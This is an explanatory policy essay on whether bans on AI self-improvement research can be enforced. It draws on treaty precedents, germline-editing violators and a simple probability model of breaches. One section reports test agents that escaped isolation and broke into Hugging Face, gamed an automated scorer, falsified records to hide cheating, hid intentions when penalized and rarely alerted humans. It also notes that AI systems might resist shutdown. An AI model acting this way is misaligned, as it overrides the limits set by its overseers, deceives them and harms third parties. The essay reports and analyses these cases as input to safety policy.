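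Every step has precedents. The UN imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme, and the United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show governments are willing to act but do not show that the action works.

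The targets in those cases were mostly large and in known places. A data centre with 100,000 chips is a similar target, and an air strike could disable it for a long time. A cluster of sixteen chips in an office building would be almost impossible to attack without killing bystanders, and bombs would not destroy a training method that researchers had already copied. Force could therefore support a limit on large training runs much better than a ban on research.

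The threat of force is also much weaker between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Both have nuclear weapons, so neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war. Each would have to rely mainly on the other's fear of restarting the race. Scher and colleagues admit that a leader who suspected a secret foreign project might leave the treaty and try to build superintelligence first.

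Together the two countries would have a lot of influence over other countries. Under the draft, members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and could stop them from renting chips or using AI models remotely. Countries that joined could buy chips and use them under supervision. This would make membership attractive to most governments, but a country could join, build chip factories and then withdraw. The draft is therefore stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips, and the council could limit how many chips the world produces each year.

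Splitting a project between countries would not make it legal. If a company in one member country hired a researcher in a second to run experiments on chips in a third, each of the three governments would have to stop its part of the project. This is stricter than the current rules on gene editing, which do not prevent someone from editing an embryo in one country and transferring it in another.

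The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and so did North Korea, which withdrew. Most governments still consider the treaty a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear powers low. Scher and colleagues cannot use the same standard for their proposed treaty, because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. Their treaty would have to work better than the nuclear one, even though the activity it bans is easier to hide.

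No such treaty is close. At the UN in September 2026, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI as a race that the United States was winning. Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna urged him to discuss limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist. They suggest starting with measures that build trust, such as sharing information, and adding the restrictions later.

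### Resilience instead of prohibition

If some researchers and governments are likely to escape any ban, a society could prepare for the consequences instead. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They think how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than what AI can do. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to reform institutions to provide it.

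Resilience has an advantage over a ban because it does not depend on catching anyone. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer from an AI-assisted attack whether the attacker used a legal model, a secret one or one built abroad. Better screening for new diseases also helps no matter which model an attacker used. Neither measure requires an agreement with China or a decision about which experiments count as AI self-improvement research.

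Scher and colleagues support such defensive work but think it is not enough. They argue that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are much cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have better AI for a while before anyone had repaired every important system. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for.

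The disagreement is mostly about what AI will be able to do. If organizations adopt new AI slowly and its dangers resemble familiar ones, such as cyberattacks and epidemics, resilience would prevent much of the harm without giving police and inspectors new powers over scientists. If one system could outwit every institution at once, better institutions would offer little protection, and even a ban that many people broke might be worth having because it would delay such a system. Governments can improve hospitals' software and disease screening before settling this, since both would be useful in either case.

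## What do defections reveal?

Some people will break any ban on cheap research. How much that matters depends on how many of them stay hidden and how far the results of a single breach can spread.

### Who breaks a research ban

A researcher who wants to do something forbidden can claim that the rule permits it, do it secretly, take it abroad or lobby for a different rule. He Jiankui combined several of these methods. He hid his trial, told a critic that it met the 2017 criteria and considered a company based in Thailand. According to an unnamed source in Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, he and John Zhang discussed their plans for a clinic in October 2018 with officials in Hainan, a Chinese island province whose government wants it to become a centre of medical tourism.

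Others have mostly used only one method. Zhang took his mitochondrial procedure to Mexico. Denis Rebrikov asked for permission in Russia and did not go ahead without it. The American start-ups have so far worked openly and have not transferred an embryo. Nobody has shown that a government edited babies itself.

He Jiankui seems to have wanted recognition most, and a scientist who wants recognition eventually has to disclose the work. His application for ethics approval compared the project to IVF, which had earned a Nobel Prize, and his publicist told Science that he cared about money mainly as a way to change things. Provincial investigators blamed "personal fame and gain".

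An AI company that finds a better training method can profit without telling anyone, because customers see only a better or cheaper model. Germline laws also never had to stop an existing industry, whereas several companies already use AI to improve AI and publish figures on how much. If that work became illegal, the most common violators would probably be companies that relabeled it "product engineering" or "safety research" and said they were complying. Wording as loose as Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty would make them hard to convict.

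Moving AI research abroad would also be easier, because a researcher can run experiments in a foreign data centre from home, while somebody has to carry a frozen embryo across a border. The draft treaty would require every member country to prevent such remote work, so it would tend to move to countries that had not joined and had enough chips.

AI companies could also lobby against the ban. They have far more money than the germline start-ups, and they could argue that a rival country would get ahead. Lobbying breaks no rule, but it can end a ban. For example, software companies that were losing sales helped to end the American controls on encryption.

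Governments have stronger motives in AI too. If a government edited embryos, it would wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, and the advantage would be doubtful even then. A better training method could help its companies and armed forces within months.

### The breaches nobody hears about

Most of what outsiders know about germline violators comes from people who wanted attention. He Jiankui posted his trial in a public registry and had a press campaign ready. Rebrikov told *Nature* about his plans before he had edited an embryo for a patient. A clinic that edited an embryo for one wealthy couple and never published would not appear in this record, so the known cases may make violators look more interested in fame than they usually are.

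The lack of other known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody else has tried. Suppose three clinics had secretly produced edited children, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of exposure by now. There would be a 73 percent chance (0.9³) that all three were still secret. Someone who had considered "three secret clinics" and "none" equally likely should lower the probability of three secret clinics only from 50 percent to 42 percent after hearing of no cases. If each clinic had a 50 percent chance of exposure, that probability would fall to 11 percent. Nobody knows whether the real chance of exposure is closer to 10 or 50 percent.

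Large projects can stay hidden too. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little detailed evidence until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The programme's size did little to expose it because its many insiders all lived under the same secret police.

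A secret AI project might leave fewer traces than either of these, with no child to test and no outbreak of disease.

### When the violator is an AI system

Germline laws apply to people and institutions. A ban on AI research would also have to deal with AI agents that break rules on their own initiative.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and broke into parts of its systems. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. No human directed the attack, as the criminologists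 Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) point out in *Deviant Machines*, although people had set the tasks and built the environment.

Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack found that about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. At least one agent refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the group.

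Words such as "wanted" describe what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not show what caused their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also spent only six days investigating at OpenAI, studied mainly one week of activity and could not question the model that did most of the attacking. Because there was so much text, they left much of the reading to AI agents running on a model that had itself taken part. OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators say they noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

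The agents were cheating on a test rather than improving AI, but an agent told to make a model train faster could adopt a forbidden method in much the same way. The attack has already influenced the debate about bans. Axios reports that Sanders cited it when he announced his bill.

Outsiders hear about only some of these incidents, because the company that runs the agents also keeps the records. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Even the higher number includes only the incidents OpenAI had noticed. Lemieux and Abouzeid write that OpenAI's monitors checked 20 percent of the samples in the training runs behind two reported cases.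 Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four incidents.

A list of incidents also doesn't show how often agents behave well. The UK AI Security Institute has published one of the few actual rates. In July it ran 122 hacking tests with internet access and found unauthorized actions in ten of them, or about 8 percent. It had switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

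### What deterrence means for an AI agent

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. Lemieux and Abouzeid looked for deterrence in the 2026 incidents and concluded that classical deterrence "has no referent in the record". The developers, their partners and the victims bore the consequences. OpenAI did deactivate the model that led the attack, which prevents that model from attacking again, whether or not it deters others.

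*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends the use of penalties. It argues that an agent is anything whose behaviour tends to bring about particular results, whether or not it feels fear or desire. An agent that is good at reaching its goals should learn to follow a rule if breaking it reliably means losing the computers or money it needs for those goals.

The July agents responded to a threatened penalty by hiding their cheating. Their instructions warned that they would fail if they used any method except the intended one. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject those answers, so they put a great deal of work into making the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had never set up such a check. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records, all of them apparently small tests.

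Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that the threat changes how people offend rather than whether they do. Lemieux and Abouzeid see something similar in AI training, citing an experiment in which Bowen Baker's team penalized models for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning. The models learned to hide their intentions and kept misbehaving. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found in *Guardrails Between Agents* that punishment did not change the behaviour of the punished agents in a simulated town. However, they used only one AI model, one agent committed most of the crimes, and they had helped design the alternative they were testing.

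Developers could try to give AI agents something to lose. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. The remedy could then do more harm than the original problem, since a ban depends on people being able to inspect AI systems and switch them off.

Another approach is to build agents that treat the law as binding even when nobody threatens them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contrasts this with sanctions such as disabling or destroying an agent. Building such agents would be better if developers could do it reliably, but the July attack suggests they cannot yet. Threats might be useless against an AI that escaped human control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that lawsuits, economic sanctions and even force could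 lose their effect on a system able to copy itself and secure its own computing power.

California's lawsuit instead seeks penalties from the company. It asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But the court could count violations differently, and the state also wants orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI replies that it has investigated the problem openly and that every major AI laboratory has found similar behaviour.

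Preventive measures have a better record with agents than punishment does. OpenAI reported a hundredfold reduction in the behaviour under the setup it uses for its products. Anthropic found that one of its models attacked much less often when it saw signs that the attack was unauthorized. Lemieux and Abouzeid also recommend giving agents an approved way to abandon an impossible task. Under a research ban, a company could let agents abandon a target when the only way left to reach it was a forbidden method.

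### How many breaches a ban can tolerate

Let n be the number of groups capable of the forbidden research, and p the chance that any one of them succeeds in a given year. If the groups succeed or fail independently and p stays the same, the chance of at least one success in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

If n is 1,000 groups and p is 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance that at least one group succeeds within ten years is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. If the authorities stop nine in ten attempts in time, p falls to 1 in 100,000 and the chance falls to about 10 percent. To reduce it to 1 percent, they would have to stop 99 in 100 attempts. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured n or p for AI research.

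A long ban is harder to keep than a short one. Even if the authorities stopped nine in ten attempts, the chance of a success within 50 years would be 39 percent. Better methods and cheaper chips would probably also raise the annual chance of a success. If it rose by 30 percent a year, the chance of a success within ten years would be 35 percent instead of 10.

The groups would not be independent in practice. If they were all missing the same idea or waiting for the same model to leak, they would tend to succeed together. A decade without any breach would be more likely than the formula gives, but the first breach would probably be accompanied by others. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 groups succeed in the same year or not at all, the chance of any success in ten years is 0.1 percent at the original p.

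A 10 percent risk may be acceptable for one kind of breach and far too high for another. Nobody can copy an edited child. A person with one edited copy of a gene passes it to half of their children on average, so if every carrier had two children, there would be about one carrier in each generation. The harm therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of breaches, and a ban that stops nine in ten breaches prevents about nine-tenths of the harm, although the remaining breaches may still injure children.

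A published algorithm can spread as PGP did, so the first breach causes most of the damage and stopping the next nine achieves little. Enforcement can, however, delay the first breach. With the original numbers, the average wait is about ten years if nobody enforces the ban and about 100 years if the authorities stop nine in ten attempts, provided p does not rise.

A violator who keeps a new method secret does less damage at first, because fewer people can use it, but is harder to catch. A research ban could also survive more breaches if governments controlled the large computing clusters that violators would need to exploit a new method fully.
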